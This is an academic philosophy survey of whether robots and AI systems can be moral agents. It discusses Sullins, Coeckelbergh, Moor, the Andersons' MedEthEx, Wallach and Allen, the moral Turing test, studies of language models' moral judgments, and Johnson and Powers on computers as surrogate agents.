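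Even if Danaher is right, his argument doesn't apply to the robots of 2006. Sullins concedes that no robot of his time or the near future is as cognitively capable as a guide dog. He claims only that some robots have more in common with the dog than with a hammer.

Another of Danaher's examples shows why sentience matters here. The neuroscientist José Delgado put electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio signal to stop it from charging at him. Dog owners could in principle control their dogs the same way, but we don't ask them to, and Danaher thinks the main reason is that it would be cruel. Few people would object to a remote off switch on a robot. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that we can't decide how much control to demand from the people responsible for a robot without taking a view of its moral status.

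The comparison with dogs is still useful for deciding who is responsible for what a robot does. People are responsible for dogs they can't fully control, and Sullins proposes treating robots in police work and war like trained guard dogs. Most of the praise or blame would go to the owners and operators, and the main moral question would be whether to use such a machine at all. This is sensible whether or not robots feel anything, but it gives us no reason to call them moral agents.

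### The three questions

A guide dog acts without anyone steering it, unlike a telerobot. Sullins counts the Predator, NASA's Mars rovers and many deep-sea explorers as telerobots, and he holds that their operators supply the moral reasoning. He worries about the operators of armed telerobots, because distance might make it easier for them to decide to hurt someone.

With an autonomous robot, Sullins compares the programmers to parents, who influence what their children do but are not the only cause of it. He concludes that some of the moral agency may lie with the robot, alongside its programmers, builders, sellers and users. To find out whether it does, he asks three questions:

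1. "Is the robot significantly autonomous?"
2. "Is the robot's behaviour intentional?"
3. "Is the robot in a position of responsibility?"

Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent if the answer to all three questions is yes at a reasonable level of abstraction. He interprets each question in a weak sense.

Sullins calls a machine autonomous if no other agent or user directly controls it. The better it achieves its goals without such control, the more agency it has. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which proposes criteria for moral agents built on language models, includes a similar criterion called "functional autonomy". The system should handle complex moral tasks and new situations without constant human oversight, but it needn't have free will. Sullins grants that bacteria, ecosystems and computer viruses are autonomous in his sense, so autonomy alone can't make something a moral agent.

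Behaviour is "intentional" if it is so complex that we can explain it only by saying, in everyday terms, that the robot is predisposed or intends to do good or harm. The behaviour must seem deliberate, but the robot needn't have intentions in any philosophically rigorous sense.

To satisfy the third question, the robot must fill a social role that carries responsibilities, and its behaviour must make sense only if we ascribe to it a "belief" that it has a duty, such as a duty to care for its patients. Sullins says this belief can be "merely apparent", as long as whatever serves as the belief in the program leads the robot to deal with moral problems.

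### A drone, a vacuum cleaner and a nurse

The Predator drone fails the first question because people control it remotely. Sullins says a robot must not even be "temporarily behaving as" a telerobot, which suggests a machine's status could change during a flight. A drone that lost its radio link and flew home by itself would be autonomous until the link came back, but it would still fail the second question because a simple instruction to return would explain what it did.

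For a robot vacuum cleaner, the answer to the first question is yes, because it chooses its own route across the floor. Nobody needs to credit it with an intention to do good or harm, though its owner may say that it "wants" to get under the sofa. A rule about turning when it hits something explains most of what it does. It has a job, but we can explain its behaviour without supposing that it believes it has a duty to anyone.

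Sullins gives the robot nurse as an example of a machine that could pass all three tests. It would work without direct control, behave as if it meant to help, and understand its part in the health care system's responsibility towards the patient. By "understands" he presumably means apparent understanding, since he has already said that apparent beliefs are enough. He adds that no such machine was available.

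The care robot that withheld the painkillers falls well short of this. It is autonomous in the engineering sense and works in a role that involves duties, but its programmed waiting time fully explains why the drawer stayed closed.

Sullins is less clear about machines between the vacuum cleaner and the nurse. He sets out to defend the moral agency of robots "even at the humble level of autonomous robotics technology today", yet says anything less capable than the nurse would not be a full moral agent. He reconciles these claims by calling modest robots "moral agents of a sort" at some levels of abstraction. Such robots would deserve some moral consideration, so we would need a good reason to destroy them, but we wouldn't have to treat them as equals. He also warns against using them as if they were full moral agents.

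Ronald Arkin complained in 2007 that Sullins's position "unnecessarily complicates" deciding who is responsible for immoral actions. In a later revision of the paper, Sullins replies that machines that are our moral equals are still some way off, but that we must grant them that status as soon as they deserve it. This doesn't really answer Arkin's question of whom to blame, which the guard-dog proposal answers by giving most of the blame to people.

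### When a better explanation is available

Suppose a robot nurse lowers its voice at night, goes back to a patient who has been crying and refuses to show her records to a visitor. Her family can't make sense of this without saying that the robot wants to look after her. Then an engineer shows them that the program schedules another visit when the camera detects tears. The family had to talk about intentions only because they didn't know about the program. If the second question is about what a particular observer must say to make sense of the robot, the robot could stop being a moral agent as soon as the engineer explained it, much as Menace stopped being an agent when someone looked into its matchboxes.

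Sullins could reply that one reasonable level of abstraction is enough and that the family's level is reasonable, but he doesn't say what makes a level reasonable. A better reply is that explaining a robot's behavior in terms of intentions can be useful even when we have the code. Two robot nurses with quite different programs might both protect their patients' privacy. By saying that both aim to do so, we can describe a similarity that we could easily miss if we read either program line by line.

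This reply justifies talking about a robot's intentions, but the usefulness of such talk doesn't show that the robot has any. *Artificial Moral Agency*, a philosophy thesis, uses Powers's distinction between external and internal intentionality. A system has external intentionality if describing it in terms of intentions explains it well. Internal intentionality also requires a state inside the system that makes those explanations work. Sullins requires only external intentionality. The thesis argues that moral agents need both, but that an inner mechanism can qualify if it functions as an intention. It also argues that artificial systems routinely have such mechanisms.

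On that view, the engineer's information could either support or weaken the claim that the robot intends to comfort patients. If the program simply sent the robot to visit whenever a patient cried, that would be poor evidence of such an intention. The evidence would be better if the program tracked the patient's distress, tried several ways to reduce it and gave up those that failed.

Even a real intention wouldn't make the robot a moral agent. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Semler also calls accounts like Sullins's "highly revisionary". Sullins's third question is meant to fill this gap, but a robot's apparent belief in a duty is enough only if appearing to grasp a duty is as good as grasping it. Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*,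 denies that it is, arguing that a robot would feel no pain or worry if someone took off one of its wheels, and that people could at most program it to behave as if it cared about itself or anyone else. Sharkey concludes that we should keep robots out of roles that call for moral decisions, including nursing the old and minding children. For the robots of 2006, Sullins's own warning leads to much the same policy.

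Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a related objection to calling language models moral agents. These programs calculate probabilities for the next piece of text and usually select it partly at random. Keshet argues that such calculations fully characterise what the models do, that their apparent intentionality is derived and not their own, and that random variation isn't choice. The first point isn't decisive, since a complete account of a person's brain wouldn't show that the person has no intentions. Keshet's further claim, that the models don't own their outputs as commitments, is a stronger objection to Sullins. A nurse who promises to come back at six has made a commitment and can let the patient down, while a machine that produces the same sentence may only seem to have made one.

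### Whether we know any better with people

Sullins answers any demand that robots have real intentions by arguing that we can't prove humans have them either. If behaviour is enough for us to treat a nurse as meaning well, it seems unfair to ask more of a robot that behaves the same way.

The reply succeeds against anyone who demands certainty, but behaviour isn't our only evidence that other people have minds. *Artificial Moral Agency* sets out several grounds for believing that other people are conscious, some of which also support believing that they have intentions. I know that I have a mind, other people are built like me and share my evolutionary history, and it would be strange if I were the only one with a mind. These grounds are much weaker for a robot, and its kind behaviour has an obvious alternative explanation, which is that a company designed it to seem kind. This doesn't prove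 that the robot has no intentions, but it justifies asking for more evidence than we ask of a human nurse.

### Coeckelbergh on appearance

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, also starts from the difficulty of knowing other minds, but doesn't conclude that robots really are moral agents. On what he calls the standard account, a moral agent must act freely and know right from wrong, and both require consciousness. He objects that we can't check these conditions even in one another. In daily life we don't try, but praise and blame people according to how they appear to us. Courts do try to establish what the accused was thinking, but he says they too have only appearances to go on.

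Coeckelbergh therefore proposes that we stop asking what robots really are and study how they appear to us and how that affects us. A robot that seems to act on mental states has "virtual agency". If it also seems free and able to apply moral rules and use moral imagination, it has virtual moral agency, and we are justified in holding it virtually responsible. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) finds that both sides of the current debate over AI still assume that the question is which properties the system has, a question Coeckelbergh had set aside 17 years earlier.

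Coeckelbergh wants to keep humans special, and he thinks Floridi and Sanders fail to do so because they lower the threshold for moral agency. He keeps the free, self-conscious and rational human being as his standard, but a robot only has to appear to be one to meet it. He also wants to explain why a humanoid robot seems to be someone and a speed bump doesn't, even though both change what we do.

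Coeckelbergh thought the robots of 2009 failed even this test. Neither they nor pets appeared to him to be moral agents, so he would blame the users and designers for any harm unless they could show that they were not responsible. If a robot did pass, it would be virtually responsible and could be virtually punished, which would only require it to look unhappy. This at least gives some meaning to the idea of holding a robot responsible, which *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* describes as hard even to understand in practice. But Coeckelbergh doubts that punishing robots would do much good beyond satisfying a wish for revenge, and he fears it would make society less humane.

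Coeckelbergh's approach gives up on answering whether the robot itself did wrong. It also makes mistakes harder to explain. He compares social life to the theatre, where we don't ask whether an actor really has the character's desires. But nobody arrests the actor who plays Macbeth, because everyone knows the murder was only an appearance. Coeckelbergh allows that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, and he could say that we correct one appearance by looking at others, as when an expert exposes a forged diary. But then the engineer's account of the robot nurse should count too, and we again have to ask what goes on inside the machine.

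The people who make robots also control how they look, and Coeckelbergh himself says that we can give them whatever mask we want. Suppose a company sells the painkiller program in two forms, a plain cabinet and a robot with a worried face that apologises and seems to agonise over each refusal. Both keep the drawer shut for the same reason and leave the old woman in the same pain. On his account, the robot with the face comes closer to sharing the responsibility, which would give a company that wanted to avoid blame a reason to choose that design.

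## Machines that reason about ethics: Moor, the Andersons, Wallach and Allen

Several writers in the debate cared more about how well a machine makes decisions than about whether it looks concerned. They set aside whether a machine could be a full moral agent and asked which ethical abilities people could build into one. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) described the task as getting artificial agents "to act as if they were moral agents". The three disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but they didn't think engineers had to wait for the answer.

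Their practical reason was that hundreds of engineers may work on one system, and often none of them can predict what it will do in a new situation. Allen once drove from Texas to California and had his credit card refused at a petrol pump, because the card company's computer flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home as suspicious. A person lifted the block when he rang the company. Allen and colleagues ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused someone we love a life-saving operation. The patient would not be protected by the fact that such a system might be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire. They concluded that a system must be able to recognise possible harm and take it into account.

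### Moor's four kinds

In Philosophy Now, Moor classifies machines by how much ethics they can handle. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive at appointments on time, and so do the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar's camel races. Moor also imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of each year. Its effects are good until the end of 1999 and harmful afterwards, even though its code hasn't changed.

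An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is close and a cash machine that checks the customer's balance and limits daily withdrawals. The care robot that withheld the painkillers is also an implicit ethical agent. Its designers set a fixed waiting time to prevent overdoses, but the robot does not weigh the risk of an overdose against a night of pain.

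An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor described such a machine as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. An explicit version of the care robot would have to treat the old woman's pain as a reason to open the drawer and weigh it against the danger of a second dose. Moor had to take his examples from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws, which require them to protect humans, obey orders and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Moor thought the laws were flawed, because a robot that had to prevent all harm might roam the world looking for people to rescue, or interfere with any risky plan its owner made.

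Full ethical agents make ethical judgements about a wide range of situations and have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's main example was a normal adult human being. He thought it speculative whether a robot could ever be a full ethical agent. He recommended aiming for explicit ethical agents because they would be useful and philosophically interesting but "not so sophisticated that they might never exist".

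Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. Moor could accept this objection, call them ethical machines instead, and keep his ranking of what they can do. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the ranking's value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

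Moor thought the most serious objection to his project was that ethics depends heavily on common sense, which computers lacked. In response, he proposed starting with limited situations in which a machine might do well enough, such as distributing aid after a hurricane. He added that a machine's competence doesn't settle whether to let it decide. For example, a woman would be justified in wanting to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot could choose it very competently.

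### Jeremy's arithmetic

The Andersons tried to build something close to an explicit agent for one narrow purpose. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two programs. The first, Jeremy, follows Jeremy Bentham's principle that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. For each possible action, the user lists everyone affected and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel, from +2 to −2, and how likely this is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies each person's two numbers and adds up the results for each action.

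Suppose a nurse could spend her free hour visiting one lonely patient or playing cards with two others. The visit would very likely please the lonely patient a great deal (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) and might somewhat displease one of the other two (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5), for a total of 1.1. The card game would very likely please both players somewhat, for a total of 1.6, so Jeremy recommends the card game.

Anderson and colleagues thought a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, since it would be impartial and wouldn't make arithmetic mistakes. They gave up on the theory because it can justify violating someone's rights. With suitable numbers, Jeremy would recommend killing one person to save five.

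The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises, avoiding harm and doing good, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, beyond using intuition. The Andersons hoped a program could extract a procedure from cases on which ethicists agreed.

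### Four patients and a rule

Their medical program, MedEthEx, advises on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

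An ethicist grades each action on each duty. Grades for harm and benefit run from −2 to +2. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. There are 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. The table lists each set of grades in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

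| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
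| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he has resigned himself to being an outcast | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program also received each case with the two actions swapped, as an example of a wrong answer. It then subtracted one action's grades from the other's and searched for conditions that held in all the right answers and in none of the wrong ones. This method is called inductive logic programming. MedEthEx arrived at four conditions and prefers one action to another if any of them holds:

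1. The action is at least 3 points ahead on autonomy.
2. It is no more than 1 point behind on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
3. It is at least 1 point ahead on harm and no more than 2 behind on autonomy.
4. It is at least 3 points ahead on benefit and no more than 2 behind on autonomy.

Together these amount to a simple rule. The health worker should try again to change the patient's mind only if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life.

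A new patient, for example, refuses an antibiotic because a friend has wrongly told him that it destroys the kidneys. He faces severe harm without the drug, but taking it would not otherwise improve his life. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 on harm, 0 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −2, 0 and +1. Trying again is therefore 4 points ahead on harm, level on benefit and 2 points behind on autonomy. This meets the third condition, so MedEthEx advises the health worker to try again. If the patient had understood the facts and still refused, accepting would have scored +2 on autonomy, 3 points ahead of trying again. This would have met the first condition, and the program would have advised the worker to accept.

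The Andersons chose not to weight each duty and add up the scores, as Jeremy does with pleasures, because they thought weights too crude to express how duties relate to each other. Their own table supports this. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The cancer patient's case requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *h* + *b* must be greater than *a*. The religious patient's case requires 4*h* + 4*b* < 3*a*, so *h* + *b* must be less than three-quarters of *a*. No positive weights satisfy both. A different grading scale might avoid the conflict, but with these grades a fully autonomous refusal works more like a veto than a heavy weight.

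The principle learned from four examples also covers the 14 cases that Anderson and colleagues had held back, which is impressive. But the correct answers came from two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist, so the result shows that the rule agrees with the ethicists whose answers it learned from. The Andersons chose medicine partly because medical ethicists agree with each other more than other ethicists do. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, which describes a later project in health care, explains that the method is hard to extend because a program that learns from labelled examples needs a definite answer for each one, and ethical cases rarely have an answer that everyone accepts.

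A person also makes many of the moral judgments before the program starts. The hardest question in the case is probably whether the frightened patient's refusal is fully his own, and MedEthEx grades this from the health worker's answers to a series of questions. Anderson and colleagues chose to start with programs that advise people, because people can supply information the machine lacks, make the final decision and take over when ethicists disagree. Their long-term goal was a machine that followed ethical principles itself.

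MedEthEx is a very small explicit agent by Moor's definitions, because it represents duties and resolves conflicts between them. Replacing it with a printed card listing the 18 cases and their answers would not change the advice. The card would be at most an implicit agent, which supports Moor's remark that the difference can be one of degree. Unlike the card, the program can revise its rule when an ethicist gives it a new case. With *GENETH*, a later program of the same type, people can also trace each verdict to the cases behind it and use those cases to justify it.

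### Rules, learning and both together

Wallach and Allen wanted machines to have the ability to cope with situations their designers had not foreseen, which they called functional morality. With Smit, they compared two ways of producing it. In a top-down design, engineers start with an ethical theory or a set of rules, such as the Ten Commandments, Kant's categorical imperative or Asimov's laws, and work out how a program could apply it. In a bottom-up design, a program tries various actions and learns from the rewards it receives for good ones, or engineers let a population of programs evolve.

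Top-down designs are difficult because the machine has to know so much. Wallach points out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that even the simple-sounding utilitarian rule would require extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the consequences of each action. Jeremy avoids this problem only because its user types in the pleasures. Rules can also conflict, as when two people give one of Asimov's robots opposite orders.

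Bottom-up designs had a different weakness, because the learning methods then available were inadequate. Wallach wrote in 2009 that they fell far short even of the learning seen in very young children. That complaint is much weaker now that language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Another problem remains, which is that a machine that has learned from rewards may behave well for years without anyone being able to state the rule it follows or tell where the rule will fail. Allen, Varner and Zinser had called top-down designs safer because they promise an ideal standard to govern what the machine does.

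In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), Wallach, Franklin and Allen expected that engineers would eventually need hybrid systems, in which learned habits supply flexibility and explicit principles check the results. Wallach and Allen had already used virtues as one model for such systems in *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up*, a chapter of *Moral Machines* (2009). A virtue such as honesty can be described in words, but people acquire it mostly through practice.

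Franklin's model of human cognition, LIDA, gave Wallach and colleagues a more detailed plan. LIDA runs through five to ten cycles per second and selects an action in each. In every cycle, groups of processes compete for attention, and the model broadcasts the winning group's contents to all the other processes, which helps it choose what to do next. A quick, value-laden reaction might take one cycle, while a difficult choice could take many, with both feelings and rules able to influence it. They admitted, however, that no computer system could yet make sophisticated moral decisions.

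The main difficulty for a hybrid is deciding what happens when its parts conflict. Suppose a care robot has learned from grateful families to give medicine to patients who cry, but also has a rule against early doses. If the rule always takes priority, the robot can't act on what it has learned, even when doing so might have helped the old woman with the wrong dosage record. If the learned habit can sometimes override the rule, the rule no longer guarantees her safety. Wallach and colleagues recognise that designers must specify how the two processes interact, but a general call for hybrids doesn't provide a way to do it.

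MedEthEx is a modest hybrid because its duties came from a theory and its way of ranking them came from cases. Wallach and colleagues, however, list the Andersons' work among the top-down approaches.

### The moral Turing test

People who disagree about ethics will also disagree about whether a machine has got it right. In a 2000 paper, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a way around this problem called the moral Turing test, which keeps the typed conversation of Turing's original but restricts it to morality. A machine counts as a moral agent by this standard if the questioners can't tell it from a human being better than by guessing.

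The test rewards a machine for resembling people rather than for being good, so a machine that gave wiser answers than any person might be identified as the machine and fail. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw this problem and suggested a comparative version, in which the judges read about what a human and a machine did and say which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't pick it significantly more often than the human.

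Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, raised further doubts about the test. Some people whom everyone considers decent might fail it because they argue badly. A machine, like a confidence trickster, could pass by talking well about morality and still behave badly, since the test as first described examines only what is said.

The worry about machines that are too good turned out to be realistic. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults read moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4. Without knowing the source, participants rated the model's reasoning as better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the source, they were right more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 therefore did well by the comparative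 standard but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good. Philosophers still dispute the value of such tests. Bohn defended the idea in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot published a critical discussion in 2024, and Bohn replied in 2025.

### Data without meaning

Stahl had a more basic reason to think computers would fail. He defined information as data with meaning and argued that computers of his time processed only the data. His example is a man who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. The act might be a rescue if a skater was about to hit her, a favour if she had asked for a push, and attempted murder if a lorry was coming. A bird might have startled the man, or he might have taken drugs. Any real situation contains endlessly many such facts, and Stahl thought no algorithm could decide in advance which matter. People can tell because they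 grew up taking part in the practices that give the facts meaning. He took from Wittgenstein the idea that a word's meaning lies in its use, and concluded that a computer would have to take part in that use before it could understand moral language.

The painkiller robot fits this description well. Its record listed a dose at a certain time, but it had no information that people drop tablets, or that a woman who asks again so soon might have dropped hers.

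The best reply for programs like MedEthEx is that the health worker finds the relevant facts, so the machine doesn't need to. This concedes Stahl's point and limits the machine to cases that somebody has already interpreted. Language models allow a stronger reply. They have learned from a vast record of people using moral words, and a current model can list the facts that would change our view of the man on the pavement. If meaning lies in use, learning from so much use ought to give a model some grasp of what those words mean, and these models now take part in conversations too.

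Stahl could answer that reading about a practice is different from living in it. He suspected that a machine would need a body, emotions and a life shared with others to grasp what moral words mean. But he also said that his objection applied to the computers of the day and that he had no proof that machines would never understand meaning. His doubt that a machine could select what matters in an ordinary moral situation is now largely out of date. Whether the machine understands what it selects is a separate question, which the moral Turing test was supposed to let us avoid.

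### Duty against self-interest

At a conference in July 2008 the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a paper called "Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI". He distinguished reasoning about ethics from making an ethical decision. A program can work out what someone ought to do much as it works out what they owe in tax, but a person making an ethical decision often wants to do something other than what they ought to. Wallach and colleagues summarise his view as being that moral decisions require an appreciation of the tension between one's own interests and other people's needs, and that this will be extremely hard to build into a machine.

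MedEthEx handles only conflicts between duties to the patient. It has no interests of its own that could conflict with giving the right advice, unlike a nurse who hears a patient call at the end of a double shift and knows what she should do, but badly wants to go home.

Moor gives the best reply in his discussion of free will. He suggests that we connect morality with overcoming temptation because human nature is weak, and he asks why a robot's nature must be weak too. Engineers could build robots that were "more like angels than we are". Wallach likewise thought that machines without human desires, prejudices and fears might act more morally than people do. This seems right from the patient's point of view. She needs someone to come when she calls, and a robot that comes is at least as useful to her as a nurse who has to resist the temptation not to.

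The reply shifts the question from what an ethical decision is to what we want from a machine, more than it refutes McDermott. It works well for Moor's explicit agents, which only need to identify and weigh ethical considerations, but it leaves open whether full ethical agents have to feel temptation. It also assumes that a machine without interests of its own doesn't serve anyone else's interests. A care robot may have no wish to go home, but the company that sells it may want it to keep visits short. A designer who accepts Moor's reply still has to prevent the company's interest from determining what the robot does.

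### Language models and moral dilemmas

Moor could find explicit agents only in fiction, but there are now some serious candidates. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set a person's own interests against the common good, and others set a rule, such as not harming somebody, against the better overall result.

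The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the other dilemmas they leaned more strongly than people towards doing nothing. A second study, with 474 participants, confirmed this and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no". Their advice could therefore reverse when the researchers reworded the question, so a model might advise against both taking an action and refraining from it. The same biases appeared in a third study, with 491 participants and everyday problems adapted from posts on Reddit. Comparisons between versions of the models suggested that the biases came from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

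These results support part of Moor's description of an explicit agent. The models handled far more kinds of situation than MedEthEx could, without anyone grading the duties for them. But an explicit agent is supposed to reach its verdict from the ethical considerations, and these don't change when someone asks "Should I stay?" instead of "Should I leave?", so an agent that changes its advice is responding to something else. On this evidence, the models fall between implicit and explicit agents, because they have broad ethical knowledge that doesn't reliably control their answers. MedEthEx can't read a sentence, but it always gives the same verdict on the same grades. Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

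The finding about altruism is weaker evidence than it looks. The models were advising people or predicting what they would do, and a model gives up nothing by recommending a sacrifice. McDermott would have expected a program to do well on such questions, because it can reason about self-interest without having any of its own at stake. The answers also don't show whether a model is conscious or has free will, so they don't support calling it a full ethical agent.

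## Artefacts that matter morally but are not moral agents: Johnson and Bringsjord

Anyone who builds a program to give moral advice already assumes that what computers do matters morally. In her 2006 paper *Computer systems*, Johnson accepted this but denied that it makes a computer a moral agent. She thought the debate had pushed people into one of two mistakes. Some inferred from the importance of computers that they are, or could become, independent moral agents. Others inferred that, because computers are not agents, morality applies only to the people who use them.

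### Five conditions for an action

Johnson relies on an account of action that she and Thomas Powers drew from traditional moral philosophy. On this account, behaviour counts as an action, and so is open to moral evaluation, only if it meets five conditions. The table applies them to one of her examples, a computer whose signal turns off a life-support machine.

| Condition | Does the computer meet it? |
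|---|---|
| 1. The agent has beliefs, desires and other mental states, including an intending to act | No |
| 2. The agent does something outward and physical | Yes, it sends a signal |
| 3. The agent's internal state causes the outward event and directs it at something in the world | Yes, a change inside the computer produces the signal |
| 4. The outward event has an effect | Yes, the life-support machine stops |
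| 5. The effect is on a moral patient | Yes, it harms the person who needed the machine |

Johnson admits that "internal" and "outward" are slippery words, since a computer's internal states are as physical as its signals. But a person's brain states are physical too, so the difficulty doesn't count against computers in particular. That leaves the first condition, and her argument from it goes as follows:

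1. A moral agent must be capable of action.
2. Behaviour is action only if the agent's mental states cause it, and one of those states must be an intending to act.
3. An intending to act arises from the agent's freedom.
4. Computers have no mental states. Even if we could describe their internal states as mental, they would have no intending to act that arises from freedom.
5. Therefore, computers cannot be moral agents by themselves.

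Johnson explains the third premise with a story about two men, John and Jack. Both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, both want her to stop, and both have a gun at hand. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Their beliefs and desires are the same, so something else has to explain the difference. Johnson says John freely formed an intending to act. She concedes that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but thinks morality would make no sense without it.

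One reply is that some computers may not be deterministic either. Neural networks, for example, can learn to behave in ways that their programmers don't understand. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters. She may be right, but if we can't know whether a computer's freedom is like ours, we also can't be sure of her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" moral agents.

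Many philosophers would reject the third premise even for human beings. Compatibilists think that people can act freely even if earlier causes fully determine what they do, as long as those causes work through their own reasons. A compatibilist would say that John and Jack must have differed, perhaps because Jack was more afraid of prison. On this view, a machine with reasons of its own might be free enough, and Johnson's argument would depend on her claim that computers have no mental states. She defends that claim only briefly, saying that people who attribute mental states to computers are stretching the word "mental", and that a computer model of moral thought is not an example of moral thought just because it models it.

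### Landmines and computer worms

Moral philosophers have traditionally grouped machines with rivers and stones, as things that behave from necessity. Johnson objects that although an artefact (a physical object made by people) may behave mechanically once it exists, people chose to make it and chose what it would do. She adds that we can't understand an artefact apart from the people and practices around it, so she thinks any level of abstraction that leaves those people out is irrelevant to whether computers are moral agents.

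Johnson says that artefacts have intentionality, in a sense that doesn't require a mind. Their designers have made them "poised to behave" in a certain way when they receive a certain input. A search engine's programmers built it to turn the words someone types into results of a certain kind, without writing out the results for every possible search. This intentionality has no effect until a user supplies the input. Johnson therefore finds three kinds of intentionality when people act with a computer: the designer's, the user's and the computer's own.

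Johnson's main example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody controls the mine when it explodes, and neither the designer nor the soldiers who buried it meant to kill that child. But the designer meant it to explode under pressure and the soldiers meant it to be in that field, which explains why and where the child died. She concludes that it would be a mistake to regard the mine as morally neutral, like a natural object, or its behaviour as independent of human beings.

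She then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. The program learns from each attempt, so eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it breaks in. Johnson thinks this changes nothing, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn". The designer and user have only taken a greater risk by releasing something they don't fully understand.

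This description fits the care robot that withheld the painkillers. Its designer meant the waiting time to prevent overdoses, somebody chose to put the robot in charge of the old woman's tablets, and the robot was poised to keep the drawer shut whenever the record showed a recent dose. Asking only whether the designer or the user had bad intentions would miss the fault, which was that the robot could not find out that she had dropped a tablet. Johnson wants us to evaluate the robot's design as well as the people.

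Johnson calls computers "moral entities" because of this built-in intentionality, and says it brings them closer than natural objects to being moral agents. That is plausible for sticks and stones, but a chimpanzee is also a natural entity. It has desires and probably beliefs, so it comes closer than a landmine to meeting her first condition, although nobody designed it. Design connects an artefact to human agency but does not make it more like an agent. Brey avoids the comparison by calling artefacts "moral factors", which help to shape what happens in an arrangement of people and things.

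Johnson also has a practical reason for refusing to call computers moral agents. She fears that the label would separate what computers do from the people who design and deploy them, a concern she developed with Keith Miller in 2008. People might think that technology follows its own course and stop trying to influence it. This is a good reason to be careful with the label, but it doesn't show that the label is false. Parents still try to influence their children after they begin to regard them as moral agents.

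### Acting on someone else's behalf

In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers propose a better model than the landmine for software that carries out errands for its user. Lawyers, stockbrokers and the managers of entertainers pursue their clients' interests within the limits of a role, whereas moral philosophers usually picture an agent who pursues their own interests and has to take account of other people's. Johnson and Powers call acting for a client in this way surrogate agency, and they argue that it is a good model for the morality of computer agents.

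A client authorises a lawyer to do certain things, gives her the necessary information and expects her to stay within certain limits. Someone who uses a program to prepare a tax return does much the same. But a human surrogate often has a duty to find out what she needs to know and keep that knowledge up to date, whereas a program depends on how its designers wrote it and what its user types in. A client can also sue a lawyer who is careless or exceeds her authority. Johnson and Powers suggest that we should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents too, perhaps before anyone puts them to use.

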